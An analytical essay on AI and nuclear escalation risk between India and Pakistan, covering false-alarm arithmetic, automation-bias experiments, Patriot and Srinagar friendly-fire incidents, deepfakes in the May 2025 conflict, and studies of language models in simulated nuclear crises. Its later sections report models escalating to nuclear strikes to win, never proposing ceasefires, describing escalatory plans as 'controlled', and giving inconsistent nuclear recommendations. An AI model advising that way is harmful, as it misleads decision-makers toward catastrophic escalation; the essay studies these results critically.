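Nobody can measure *p*. A government that thinks an attack is a hundred times more likely than it is will put the chance that an alarm is real at 91 per cent when it is 9 per cent, even if its arithmetic is correct. It may also count the same evidence twice. If an assessment program has already raised its estimate of the danger because of odd radar tracks, an alarm based on those tracks is no reason to raise it further.

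The false-alarm rate would probably also rise in a crisis, with more drones in the air, more jamming and more tired crews. If it rose tenfold, to 1 per cent of days, the chance that a crisis alarm was real would fall from 91 per cent to 50.

The Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov faced this problem in September 1983, when his early-warning system reported five American missiles at its highest level of confidence. He correctly reported a malfunction. The satellites had mistaken sunlight on clouds for a launch. If he had reported an attack, his superiors would still have had to believe it, so Nazir and Imtiaz claim more than anyone can know when they call Soviet retaliation almost certain in that case in *The Algorithm and the Bomb*. Petrov later explained that a real attack would hardly begin with five missiles. A single unarmed BrahMos missile looked like an accident to Pakistan in 2022 for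 a similar reason.

A second sensor helps a great deal if it fails for different reasons from the first. If an identical but independent sensor also reports an attack on the ordinary day, the chance that the attack is real rises from 9 per cent to about 99 per cent. The gain shrinks quickly if whatever causes a false alarm in one sensor tends to cause one in the other.

| Chance that the second sensor repeats the first one's false alarm | Chance of a real attack when both report one |
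|---|---|
| 0.1% (independent) | 99% |
| 1% | 91% |
| 10% | 50% |
| 50% | 16% |
| 100% | 9% |

Two radars from different makers may still share a weakness if the same program classifies their tracks. An army gunner and an air-force controller who see the same hostile track on India's merged radar picture may be relying on a single piece of evidence, though each may find the other's agreement reassuring.

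### Trusting too much and too little

Automation bias, or relying too much on a machine, can lead people to act on a wrong recommendation, or to do nothing because the machine raised no alert. The opposite fault is algorithm aversion, in which people trust their own judgement over a machine's advice despite evidence that the machine is reliable.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested both on 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or to an enemy, using features such as the shape of its wings and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds in which they saw a partly hidden aircraft for seven or ten seconds. In most rounds they then received advice. The experimenters varied whether the advice came from an AI or a human analyst,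 whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing, and whether the advice was right.

People who knew least about AI changed their answers after its advice about 20 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for those with a moderate background in AI and 16 per cent for those with the most. Skill at the task mattered too. Participants who got every practice round wrong changed their answers after AI advice more than 25 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for those with a perfect score.

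Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. But their curve shows how often people changed their minds, and changing a wrong answer to a right one is not bias. The curve is better evidence that reliance on machines varies with experience than that people rely on them too much.

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets training as officers at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the earlier survey. The comparison covered the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against the picture. The cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of trials, against 9.0 per cent for the public. Those percentages include trials in which the advice was right. When the advice was wrong,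 the estimated chance of following it, from the statistical model, was about 8 per cent for cadets and 18 per cent for the public.

The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when told that the adviser had been extensively tested, while the comparison group hardly responded to the difference in testing. Giving more weight to a well-tested adviser is sensible if the description of its testing is true. An Indian officer who hears that a targeting program is 94 per cent accurate has a similar reason to trust it, but doesn't know what the figure measures.

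According to the study, both groups also rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials, which it takes as evidence that undue distrust is the more common fault. This figure is doubtful because the percentages seem to cover nearly every easy round with AI advice, including those in which a cadet had already given the right answer and kept it. The design would have produced about 524 such rounds among the cadets, and the percentages are based on 516. As the paper notes, people may keep an answer because they are confident in it, not because they distrust the machine.

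None of the participants came from India or Pakistan, and no lives depended on their answers. The cadets took the test in 2025 and the public in 2022, so some of the difference may come from three more years of exposure to AI. The experiment also could not test whether people overlook a threat because the machine has not flagged it. Still, most of the cadets resisted most of the bad advice, at least when they could see the evidence for themselves, which counts against the idea that soldiers will accept any machine output. But a commander looking at a location that software has inferred from 26 years of radio recordings has no such picture to check.

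Making the software more accurate may also make crews worse at checking it, because a crew whose system has always been right has had no practice at spotting its errors. Kahn and colleagues cite a review of earlier research, which found that people make more automation-bias errors with an aid that is consistently accurate than with one whose accuracy varies.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

An American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado during the invasion of Iraq. The incident is the standard example of automation bias, but the British inquiry's account is more complicated. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the software's criteria for recognising a radar-homing missile were very broad because its programmers had based them on missiles from all over the world rather than on those Iraq was known to have.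 The Tornado met the criteria as it began its descent towards its base in Kuwait.

The crew had about a minute to decide, and the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they lacked the wider picture that might have shown them that the Tornado was a friendly aircraft coming home. Two identification signals might also have saved it, but the crew lacked the codes for one, and the aircraft's transmitter for the other had a fault, probably a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit. If the crew had held their fire, the system would probably have reclassified the track as the Tornado's path changed.

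The machine mislabelled the jet, and the crew deferred to it as they had been trained to do. People had also written the criteria and left the battery only partly connected. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that the US military's investigation found no negligence and concluded that the crew had fired within the rules and in "perceived self-defense".

In a second accident, a Patriot shot down an American F-18 and killed its pilot. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), written by a psychologist who had worked on the system since the 1970s, describes how a precaution contributed to the accident. After the loss of the Tornado, commanders left the batteries in automatic mode but kept their launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone had taken a second look. Then electromagnetic interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The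 officer in charge at the battalion ordered the launchers to "ready", meaning only to prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. Its missile searched for the nonexistent target and hit the F-18 instead.

Here the machine contributed more than the officer, because it reported a threat that did not exist and fired without any further order. The officer did not trust it too much, since he was following a procedure that existed because commanders had stopped trusting it. He either did not know or had forgotten which mode the batteries were in. A clearer display might have saved the pilot, but better-calibrated trust would not have.

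The 2003 war also provides a real example of the false-alarm calculation. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, counted nine engagements of Iraqi ballistic missiles and some 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft, or more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile. The system wrongly shot down two aircraft, only about one for every 20,000 flights, but because there were so few real targets, those two made up 18 per cent of its 11 engagements. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory called that rate unacceptable.

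The same report shows why the Army had trusted the system. Patriots engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, with eight successes and one probable success, and none of the nine caused damage or deaths. The largely automatic procedure suited a heavy missile attack but did badly when many friendly aircraft were flying. India's air defences had to cope with both conditions at once in May 2025, when they faced several hundred drones while the air force was flying its own missions.

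Hawley had warned of such accidents in a 1992 paper. He recalls that after the 1991 Gulf War the Army reduced Patriot crews' training and experience, apparently because the automation seemed to work. The Army has since taught crews to question the system's classifications, but as of 2017 it had not substantially lengthened their training. Hawley argues that an automated system with a badly trained crew is fully automatic in practice, whatever its rules require.

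An army can also build too much trust into its procedures. The South Asian Voices analysis of AI-enabled targeting cites reports that Israeli personnel spent about 20 seconds checking each target proposed by Lavender, an AI system used in Gaza. Kahn and colleagues think those reports were probably wrong, and that the outcomes reflected the level of confidence commanders had chosen to accept. If so, more careful operators would have changed little, because commanders had set the tolerance for error.

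### The helicopter at Srinagar

On 27 February 2019, the day after India's strike on Balakot, an Indian air-defence missile hit an Indian Mi-17 helicopter returning to Srinagar air base while Indian and Pakistani jets were fighting about 100 kilometres away. The friendly fire killed six air force personnel and a civilian on the ground.

India's automated command network had not marked the helicopter as hostile, according to the unnamed sources in ThePrint's *IAF probe confirms 27 February Budgam chopper crash was caused by friendly fire*. Air traffic controllers were in contact with it and knew it was coming back. The missile operators still took it for a drone. Its transponder, which would have identified it as friendly, was off. Headquarters had ordered crews to keep transponders on, but the practice at Srinagar was to switch them off because they interfered with civilian signals and might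 reveal an aircraft to the enemy.

In April 2023 a court martial found the base's chief operations officer guilty on five of nine charges. Thakur reported in The Tribune that these included letting the helicopter take off with its transponder switched off and assigning it to the missile unit as a target at 10:10 am, when it was 23 kilometres away. The missile hit it at 10:14. The court ordered the officer's dismissal, but the sentence needed the air force chief's confirmation, and a High Court order had put it on hold, according to ThePrint's *Military Court orders dismissal of IAF officer for shooting down own chopper*.

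People were responsible for nearly all of this. At most, the network failed to help them. A track it has not marked as hostile has not necessarily been marked as friendly, and without the transponder it had little information to identify the helicopter. Four minutes is long enough to ask the control tower a question, so time was not the main problem. A network that automatically passed the tower's information to the missile unit might well have saved the helicopter.

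The same thing happened in 1988, with much higher casualties, when the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people aboard. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected this in favour of their own wrong conclusion. The crews at Srinagar and aboard the *Vincennes* both expected an attack. In terms of the calculation above, their estimate of *p* was so high that weak evidence convinced them they were under attack, and they overlooked evidence that they were not.

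### When an enemy wants the sensor to fail

The errors so far have been accidents, but in war an opponent also tries to cause them, using methods that long predate AI. Jamming fills a radar's receiver with noise, so that real objects disappear or the software mistakes noise for objects. Decoys imitate the signals of other objects. A cheap drone can look like an aircraft on radar, and a dummy vehicle can look like a missile launcher from above. An opponent can also feed a system false data. SIPRI warns that machine-learning systems are especially vulnerable to such attacks, which could make them misjudge a threat.

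India's electronic-intelligence application locates Pakistani units partly by their radio emissions, so an old trick might fool it. If Pakistan left a transmitter running in an empty field, the application might report a unit there. Adding drone or satellite images would help, unless Pakistan had also put a dummy vehicle beside the transmitter. Deliberate deception can make both sensors wrong at once, even if their errors are unrelated in peacetime.

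Deception also makes error rates measured in testing unreliable. A sensor that gives a false alarm on 0.1 per cent of ordinary days may give one whenever an opponent wants it to. Deception can also lead crews to trust a system too little as well as too much. Repeated false alarms can help an attacker even if nobody fires, because a crew that has spent all night responding to decoys may ignore a real missile.

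India and Pakistan each have good reason to hide their launchers and exaggerate the size of a conventional raid, but neither would normally want the other to think a nuclear attack was coming. The nuclear danger is mostly a side effect of the exaggeration. On the night of 9–10 May 2025, India sent decoy drones along with its missiles. Decoys that make 15 weapons look like 60 may confuse the gunners as intended, but they also make a limited strike look like the start of a much larger one to anyone in Islamabad who sees the same screen.

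### Fabricated media in May 2025

False information can also reach leaders through television and telephones. During the May conflict, mainstream outlets in both countries broadcast AI-generated content to support false stories about captured territory and successful attacks on strategic targets, according to Wan. Many of the falsehoods did not require AI, such as reports on several Indian television channels of a naval attack on Karachi's port that never happened.

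The public record contains fewer identified AI fakes than the alarm about them might suggest. In one video, which fact-checkers identified as a deepfake, Pakistan's military spokesman appeared to admit the loss of two aircraft. Nazir and Imtiaz describe a more dangerous fake, an AI-generated recording of a senior Pakistani commander declaring a nuclear alert, which they say circulated alongside fake satellite images of destroyed airfields. They cite no source for the recording or the images, so neither claim should carry much weight.

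In response, India ordered the social-media company X to block more than 8,000 accounts, according to the company. General Chauhan, India's chief of defence staff, said the armed forces had spent 15 per cent of their time countering fake news, according to a Times of India headline that Wan cites. For an officer on a 12-hour shift, that would be nearly two hours, a significant loss of time in a four-day conflict.

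Wan judges that AI-enabled disinformation "could easily have spiralled into an extended conflict", possibly with a direct nuclear confrontation. Nazir and Imtiaz say the same in almost the same words, so theirs should not be counted as a separate opinion. To have that effect, a fake would have to reach someone with authority, go unchecked for long enough, and change that person's decision. The fakes reached large audiences, but no public account shows that one changed a decision by either government. Wan also warns that similar efforts could "more successfully" obscure the facts in future, which implies that those in 2025 had limited success.

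Most of the false stories Wan described were about victories. Such stories can make it harder or easier to stop fighting. The public may demand more, and a government whose voters think it is winning may find it awkward to stop. But if Pakistan's leaders agreed to the ceasefire partly because they felt they had hit back, as Clary suggests, it helped them that the public believed the same. A fake report of an enemy's nuclear preparations would be far more dangerous than fake reports of victory.

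Such a fake, if well made, might also stand for hours before anyone contradicted it. On 10 May, Pakistan's own military reported a National Command Authority meeting, and the defence minister contradicted the report three hours later. India would still have had other evidence, from its own intelligence and from Washington, about whether Pakistan was moving warheads. Fakes also make true messages easier to dismiss, so a general who goes on television to explain that a missile launch was an accident may have to prove that the footage is genuine.

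The evidence therefore supports "could have spiralled" but not "easily". Officials' own statements probably did more harm than any deepfake. On the last night, the Pakistani spokesman made the unsupported claim that Indian missiles had landed in Indian Punjab, which required no AI.

### Where automation reduces error

The accidents also support much of the case for automation. The Tornado's crew might have lived if the Patriot battery had shared a picture of the airspace with other units. The Defense Science Board found that Patriot batteries could be "very much alone" on the battlefield, and recommended better connections between air-defence systems and more operator control. India has been building such connections since it lost the helicopter. Connected batteries risk sharing errors, but leaving each one to rely on its own radar had already proved deadly.

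Software also classifies more consistently than people do. It applies the same criteria at four in the morning as at noon, and jets fighting 100 kilometres away do not make it more likely to report drones that are not there. This is an advantage when the criteria are good. With the criteria it used in 2003, however, the Patriot would have classified any aircraft with the same flight path and a silent transmitter as a missile.

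Software designers can choose which kind of error to reduce. Suppose they raised the imaginary sensor's alarm threshold, so that it missed 5 per cent of attacks instead of 1 per cent but gave false alarms on only 0.01 per cent of days. On an ordinary day, the chance that an alarm was real would rise from 9 per cent to 49 per cent.

For nuclear warning in South Asia, accepting more missed alarms in exchange for fewer false ones looks like a good trade-off. Neither India nor Pakistan is known to rely on launch on warning, so leaders who missed an alarm would lose a few minutes to take shelter, while a false alarm might lead them to start preparing weapons. An air-defence crew cannot accept that trade-off, because a missile they miss may kill them. Their software will have to raise more false alarms, and the safety of everyone else in the air will depend on how the crew responds. If national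 leaders also see information drawn from a battery's tracks, they need to know that the software was set to protect the battery.

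## Whether machines advise escalation more readily than people

The second half of premise 4 is that machines lean towards escalation when they recommend a response to a threat. The machines in question are mostly large language models, the kind of program behind chatbots, which learn from huge quantities of text to write plausible answers to what people type. Researchers have tested such models in imaginary nuclear crises, with some alarming results. But people can also escalate a crisis without a machine's advice, and premise 4 holds only if the models are more aggressive than the officers and ministers they would advise.

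### How a language model could enter a crisis staff

If 300 reports reached an Indian headquarters in one evening, a language model could condense them into a page. An officer might then ask the model why Pakistan had closed a road near a missile base, and later ask it to list possible responses.

The machine has no authority at any of these steps, but each step can tilt the decision. The summary might mention the road closure but omit a report that Pakistan closes the same road every autumn. The model might label the closure "probable preparations" when "possible" would be fairer. A list of four military options and one diplomatic one makes restraint look like the odd choice. *Computer says, "war"?* (2026) treats this kind of influence on decisions to go to war as possible with existing systems, without superintelligence.

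If machines advise escalation more readily than people, how much that matters depends partly on whether anyone can check their advice. Presenters at a workshop reported by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 2025) worried more about output meant to support a rapid decision than about output that people have time to validate.

India took the first of these steps in May 2025, when its army used small language models on intelligence reports, and the Sarvam agreement would extend such software to decision support. It is not publicly known whether Pakistan's staffs use language models. No public account shows either country asking a language model whether to escalate, so the evidence on how a model might respond comes from experiments elsewhere.

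### Twenty-one games of nuclear crisis

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three models play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

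On every turn, each model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's next move, announced what it intended to do and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides chose at the same time from 30 options, which Payne had ranked on an escalation ladder. The models saw descriptions of the options but not their numbers on the ladder.

| Value | Some of the 30 options |
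|---|---|
| −95 | Surrender completely |
| −15 | Cease military activity and propose a ceasefire |
| 0 | Return all forces to their positions before the crisis |
| 100 | Wage all-out conventional war |
| 125 | Announce that nuclear weapons are under consideration |
| 175 | Move tactical nuclear weapons forward |
| 450 | Make a tactical nuclear strike on a military target |
| 725 | Make several tactical strikes and threaten strategic ones |
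| 850 | Threaten major cities and demand surrender |
| 950 | Prepare a strategic strike as a final warning |
| 1000 | Attack the capital and population centres |

At least one side engaged in nuclear signalling in every game, and both did in 95 per cent of them. Payne also reports tactical nuclear use in 95 per cent of games, meaning that at least one side reached 450 or higher on the escalation ladder. This may overstate actual use, because the ladder ranks a threat against cities (850) above a strike on a military target (450). He reports three cases in which models made strategic threats without any earlier nuclear use. If those were three separate games in which nobody went on to use a nuclear weapon, the share with actual use would still be 17 out of 21, or 81 per cent.

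All-out nuclear war was rarer. Gemini chose it once, on the fourth turn of a game in which it had been warned of an imminent enemy first strike. GPT-5.2 reached it twice without choosing it. The simulation included random accidents that could push a nuclear-level action up the escalation ladder, and these raised GPT-5.2's choices of 725 and 950 to 1000.

GPT-5.2 escalated much further in games with a deadline. Nine games had no deadline, only a maximum of 40 turns, while the other 12 ended after a stated number of turns, between 12 and 20. The median of GPT-5.2's highest action in each game rose from 175 without a deadline to 900 with one. Against the other models, it lost all four of its games without a deadline and won six of its eight games with one. Claude's median peak was around 850 with or without a deadline.

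In one game, the two states competed for a mining concession that would go to whichever held more territory after turn 15. GPT-5.2 was behind on the last turn. It wrote that nuclear use was extremely dangerous but that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat", then launched a tactical nuclear strike and won.

In a crisis, an officer who adds "we have one hour" to a question might get more aggressive advice than one who leaves it out. But Payne acknowledges that the design cannot isolate the effect of a deadline, because the games with deadlines also had different scenarios from those without. In one briefing, success required "decisive nuclear action" before the enemy was ready. In another, there was a plot to overthrow the government, and the model was told to consider all options. The mining game is better evidence because nobody's survival was at stake, but the models were still told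 that the winner would take everything.

### What the games rewarded

Eight of the 30 options were concessions of some kind, and no model chose any of them in roughly 650 decisions. Payne finds this "somewhat alarming", but the scoring makes it less surprising. After each turn, territory moved towards the side that had escalated more, generally in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough lead ended the game. A model that proposed a ceasefire while its opponent attacked would therefore lose territory. Nuclear combat wore down both sides' forces, but the score did not count civilian deaths.

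The models could see the results of earlier moves but not the scoring values. Refusing to concede may have been sensible play in a game that rewarded aggression. The scoring also helps explain why GPT-5.2 lost when it was restrained. Those defeats do not show that restraint would fail in a real crisis, where a government gains something by avoiding nuclear war even if it gives up a border post.

The models were also playing assigned roles. Payne's briefing described one of the two leaders as unpredictable, dramatic and willing to take high risks. When a model playing that leader wrote that its reputation for unpredictability was a useful tool, it may have been following the briefing. But each model played both leaders, and the differences between the models persisted, so the roles cannot explain all of their behaviour.

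Leo Keay, another researcher who simulates nuclear crises with language models, thinks the King's College games offer limited insight into real escalation. In RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, he describes giving a model military doctrine, historical cases and lessons from wargames, then running scenarios hundreds of times, including a war between the United States and China over Taiwan in 2030. Nuclear use was usually limited and tended to begin when a country was about to lose the conventional campaign, before its survival was in question.

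Keay says his tabletop exercises led to the same conclusion, but they support it less than they seem to, because he had also given the model lessons from human wargames. If the pattern is right, it is worrying for South Asia, because the destruction of a large part of Pakistan's army or air force is one of General Kidwai's four conditions for nuclear use.

### The same question, asked five times

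In a second experiment, from August 2026, models gave advice instead of playing leaders. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) used 151 short scenarios, 76 about escalation in a crisis and the rest about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. In the escalation scenarios, a model had to recommend one of five courses: no escalation, threatening conventional force, using it, threatening nuclear force, or using it. The researchers also put real countries into the same scenarios, varied the wording and shuffled the order of the answers. They asked eight American and Chinese models every question five times and collected about 380,000 responses.

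The test had no answer key, because experts disagree about what a state should do. The main measure was how often a model recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use. It ranged from 8 per cent of responses for ERNIE, made by the Chinese company Baidu, to 23 per cent for GLM, another Chinese model. Nearly all of these recommendations were for threats. No model recommended nuclear use in as many as 2 per cent of its responses, and Claude never recommended it.

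GPT-5.2 took part in both experiments, so a difference between models cannot explain why it readily used nuclear weapons in one and was reluctant to in the other. Part of the gap arises because repeated decisions can turn a small risk per decision into a large risk per crisis. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns, with two decisions on each. If every decision carried an independent 2 per cent chance of nuclear use, about 47 per cent of games would include it (1 − 0.98³¹). That is still below 81 or 95 per cent, and the rest of the gap probably comes from the scoring, the stories and the way each side's moves provoked the other.

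The benchmark's more worrying result is that the models' advice was inconsistent. Models gave the same answer in all five runs to only 43 per cent of the escalation questions. On 24 per cent of the questions, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. For the Chinese model DeepSeek, that figure was 42 per cent. A minister who sees only one answer cannot tell whether another run would have given a different one, and an officer who wants a particular recommendation may get it by asking again.

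Google's Gemini gave the most consistent answers on escalation, but they were not always cautious. It recommended no escalation more often than any other model, yet it also recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9 per cent of responses.

The rate of nuclear recommendations also varied with the country making the decision, although the scenarios were otherwise identical. Averaged across the models, it was 31.1 per cent for North Korea and 19.9 per cent for Pakistan, the second highest of nine countries. The rate for the United States was about 10 per cent, and India's was among the lowest. Jensen and colleagues do not call this bias, because some of the difference may reflect doctrine, and Pakistan does threaten early nuclear use.

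Even so, a model might offer a Pakistani staff more nuclear options than an Indian staff in the same position. Pakistan's public threats are partly meant to deter, but a model trained on them may base its advice on them. If an Indian staff asked a similar model to predict Pakistan's next move, it might overstate the likelihood of nuclear use for the same reason.

Wording had a smaller effect. Adding sentences that said the state's survival was in danger and mentioned the possibility of a strategic nuclear strike increased the nuclear rate by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek and about 4 points each for GPT and GLM. The other five models showed no significant change. All the questions were in English, so the results may not hold for a staff that works in Hindi or Urdu. The benchmark paper cites an experiment by Touchent in which some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when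 they reasoned in Japanese.

Multiple-choice questions only crudely imitate staff work. When the researchers added "none of the above" to a sample of questions, models chose it in 19 per cent of the escalation responses. In those cases they usually proposed a mixture of the listed options, such as diplomacy backed by pressure, which is closer to what a real staff would produce.

### The missing human comparison

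Nobody put the benchmark's questions to generals or diplomats, so if models recommend that Pakistan make nuclear threats a fifth of the time, that could be more or less often than Pakistani officers would. Payne's games also lack a human comparison.

Two older studies came closer to answering this question. In a 2024 study, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had models run several invented nations, and most of the models escalated, sometimes suddenly and in rare cases to nuclear use. The same year, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national-security experts in a wargame about a crisis between the United States and China. Payne summarises the result as models being "significantly more aggressive" than the experts, while the claim in the benchmark paper is only that they "can be more aggressive". This comparison is the most direct evidence for the second half of premise 4, but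 the game had no nuclear options, and the models in both studies have long since been replaced. Developers have also replaced the three models in Payne's games, so his results also come from models that a staff would no longer choose.

### What people did in Bahrain

In February 2026 BASIC ran two crisis simulations in Bahrain with members of the Indian and Pakistani nuclear policy communities. Wheeler, Sooi and colleagues (2026) describe them in *Addressing Future Nuclear Crisis Scenarios in South Asia through a Responsibility-Based Approach*. Their account is the nearest thing to a human comparison for South Asia, though the games differed from Payne's in almost every detail. Neither team was given an AI adviser.

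The teams ran two fictional states, Yellow, which resembled India, and Purple, which resembled Pakistan. Each state had a chief executive, ministers and diplomats, and a senior officer with a hotline to the other side. In the opening set by the organisers, an explosion killed civilians in Yellow's capital, and two weeks later Yellow bombed a suspected terrorist camp in Purple, although its intelligence on Purple's involvement was uncertain.

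The players then had four rounds. In each one, a team could take up to six diplomatic, military, economic or information actions, and the organisers decided the results. They ruled out accidents and significant intervention by outside powers. They did not tell the players that the fourth round would be the last, so that nobody would be tempted to make a final gamble. GPT-5.2's behaviour on the last turn of the mining game suggests this precaution was wise.

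In the first simulation, Indians played Yellow and Pakistanis played Purple. Yellow telephoned in the first round to say it had meant no harm to the Purple state, and Purple replied that it would restore its sovereignty "come what may". Purple struck Yellow's army bases in the second round, and Yellow hit back in the third. In the fourth, Purple attacked Yellow's command and surveillance networks, announced plans to convene its nuclear command council, and did not answer Yellow's hotline call. The game ended without a ceasefire.

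The organisers swapped the roles for the second simulation, so that each side played its rival, hoping that each would understand the other's fears. The swap had the opposite effect, apparently because players played the rival state with the hostile motives they already attributed to it. This crisis escalated further than the first, even though the officers spoke on the hotline in every round.

Purple struck a military base in the first round and told Yellow that it had no interest in going further. Yellow, short of time, struck back at targets including an air base that hosted nuclear-capable aircraft. According to the observers, Yellow meant to show resolve and had not consciously decided to cross a nuclear threshold. Purple's defence minister saw the attack as an attempt to weaken Purple's nuclear forces. Purple responded by striking an air base that housed nuclear assets and moving tactical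 nuclear weapons forward. By the end of the third round, the two sides had attacked each other's oil refineries, Yellow had organised car bombings and killings in Purple's cities, and Yellow's army had massed at the border.

Wheeler and colleagues call this process an "escalation cascade", in which deliberate and inadvertent escalation reinforce each other. Yellow deliberately attacked the air base, inadvertently made Purple fear for its nuclear weapons, and so provoked another deliberate attack. A remedy for only one kind would not stop the other. Clearer signals, for example, might have corrected Purple's interpretation of the strike, but they would not have removed Yellow's desire to dominate.

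On Payne's ladder, the first simulation would have peaked at about 125 and the second at about 175, the same as GPT-5.2's median in games without a deadline and far below Claude's 850. The comparison makes the people look more restrained because they had only four rounds, whereas Payne's open-ended games averaged nearly 22 turns and some of the models took more than four turns to reach nuclear use. Both the people and the models plainly acted on the assumption that one more blow would make the other side back down.

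In the fourth round of the second simulation, the human players on Purple offered a ceasefire over the hotline and Yellow accepted. Proposing a ceasefire, scored at −15 on Payne's ladder, is one of the eight options that no model ever chose. The rules may explain this difference as much as the players do, since a team in Bahrain could stop without automatically losing territory.

The paper gives two reasons for the ceasefire. Both teams felt they had done enough damage to claim victory at home, and some players had begun to fear that both sides were losing control of the crisis. The second idea comes from James Blight's study of the Cuban missile crisis, in which leaders on both sides came to see the situation itself as the enemy.

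The quoted discussions support the first reason better. Purple's chief executive told colleagues that they had enough for "a narrative of victory", and Yellow's officer spoke of a face-saving move. There are also signs that players feared losing control. Purple's defence minister warned in the last round that they were touching nuclear thresholds, and a player said afterwards that the speed of escalation had been "scary". But after Purple had agreed to stop, one of Yellow's ministers still wondered about "one more hit". The paper says in one place that awareness of shared danger may have contributed to the ceasefire, but in another that fear of losing control led the players to agree to it. Two games that differed in casting, communication and damage are not enough to isolate the effect of this fear.

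Speakers at the study's launch in August discussed whether the players had been tougher than they would be in a real crisis, since they risked neither their careers nor their lives (BASIC, 2026). If so, real leaders would be more cautious than the simulations suggest. The same doubt applies to the models, for which the simulations carried even less risk.

### An adviser without fear

If fear of losing control helped to stop the second crisis, a machine that feels no fear might weaken that restraint. Payne suggests that the taboo on nuclear weapons may rest partly on a visceral horror that models do not have. A commentary from RSIS (2025), a research school in Singapore, adds that a person responsible for a launch will feel less pressure if an AI system has supported the decision, which would make launching easier.

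Fear also drove much of the escalation in Bahrain, because players assumed the worst of their adversary and took Yellow's hurried strike for a planned attack on Purple's deterrent. A calm adviser might have helped by pointing out that the strike had other possible explanations, including haste. Scimex's *Could AI help us navigate a nuclear missile crisis?* reports on a paper arguing that AI's unemotional view could help leaders work out a rival's possible motives, provided that people keep control. Robert Peters of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, likewise wants the US military to use language models to understand how crises escalate, while keeping people in launch decisions (*AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, 2026).

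The models in Payne's games could describe the risks of escalation and still take them. In one game Claude wrote that it "may be under-weighing the risks of continued escalation" and threatened the enemy's cities on the same turn. People can do this too. Purple's defence minister told colleagues that they could accept the damage to the air base and that retaliating risked further escalation, but Purple retaliated anyway.

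A leader advised by a machine that feels no fear would still be afraid, unless the machine's reports made the danger seem smaller. GPT-5.2 described a plan for several nuclear strikes as "controlled" and "strictly limited to military targets" on the same turn that a random accident escalated the plan into all-out nuclear war. A tired prime minister who read only the summary might find that wording reassuring. The leader's fear is therefore a more reliable restraint if the model lists possible explanations for the rival's behaviour and a person describes what a strike would do.

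### Prediction and judgement

*Prediction and Judgment* (2022), by Avi Goldfarb and Jon Lindsay, divides the work between people and machines differently. It argues that AI makes prediction easier, where prediction means using available data to fill in missing information. A decision also needs judgement about which outcomes matter and how much. As prediction gets easier, judgement and good data become more valuable, just as cheap cars make roads more valuable. On this view, AI makes people more important in war.

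Even an accurate forecast does not settle whether to strike, because the decision also depends on how bad leaders think nuclear war would be. Suppose a model gives India's leaders an accurate forecast that a strike carries a 0.5 per cent chance of nuclear war. If they think nuclear war would be 100 times as bad as the strike is good, the expected loss is half the benefit and the strike looks worthwhile. If they think it would be 1,000 times as bad, the expected loss is five times the benefit and the strike looks reckless.

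A model's recommendation to strike depends on an assumption about how bad nuclear war would be, even if nobody specified one. In Payne's games, much of that assumption came from the scoring, which counted territory but not deaths. In a real military staff, it would come from the model's training and the wording of the request, where a minister is unlikely to look for it.

Goldfarb and Lindsay's argument depends on reliable prediction, which may not be possible in a nuclear crisis. Automation works best with plentiful data and clear goals. India and Pakistan have had only six crises since 1998, their leaders keep their intentions secret, and officials within each government disagree about its goals. A language model can still produce a fluent forecast, so fluency is a poor guide to whether the data can support the forecast.

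Forecasts can also change the crisis they describe. James Johnson's *AI and the Bomb* (2023), in Payne's summary, warns that opaque machine reasoning and shorter decision times could undermine the careful signalling that stability depends on. Language models can also write a detailed, convincing story about an enemy's plans from very little evidence. Suppose an Indian staff asks what Pakistan will do next, and the model ranks a nuclear alert as most likely. India disperses its aircraft as a precaution. A Pakistani staff asks its own model about the dispersal, reads that India may be preparing to strike first, and puts its nuclear forces on alert. The Indian forecast now looks correct, although it helped to cause the alert.

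A staff can guard against some of this with simple checks. Asking a model the same question five times takes minutes and would expose much of the instability seen in the benchmark. Swapping the names of the two countries would show whether the answer depends on which one is asking. Neither check would uncover a value judgement that the model makes the same way every time, so somebody also has to ask what the recommendation assumes about the consequences of being wrong. In Bahrain, Yellow rushed its decision to hit the air base at the end of a round, and a team in that position would probably skip all three checks.

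## Automated surveillance and the fear of losing nuclear forces

Premise 5 is that automated sensing makes nuclear forces look findable, which gives states a reason to act early. Unlike the harm done by wrong advice from a machine, this risk arises when the sensing is accurate, or when a rival believes it is.

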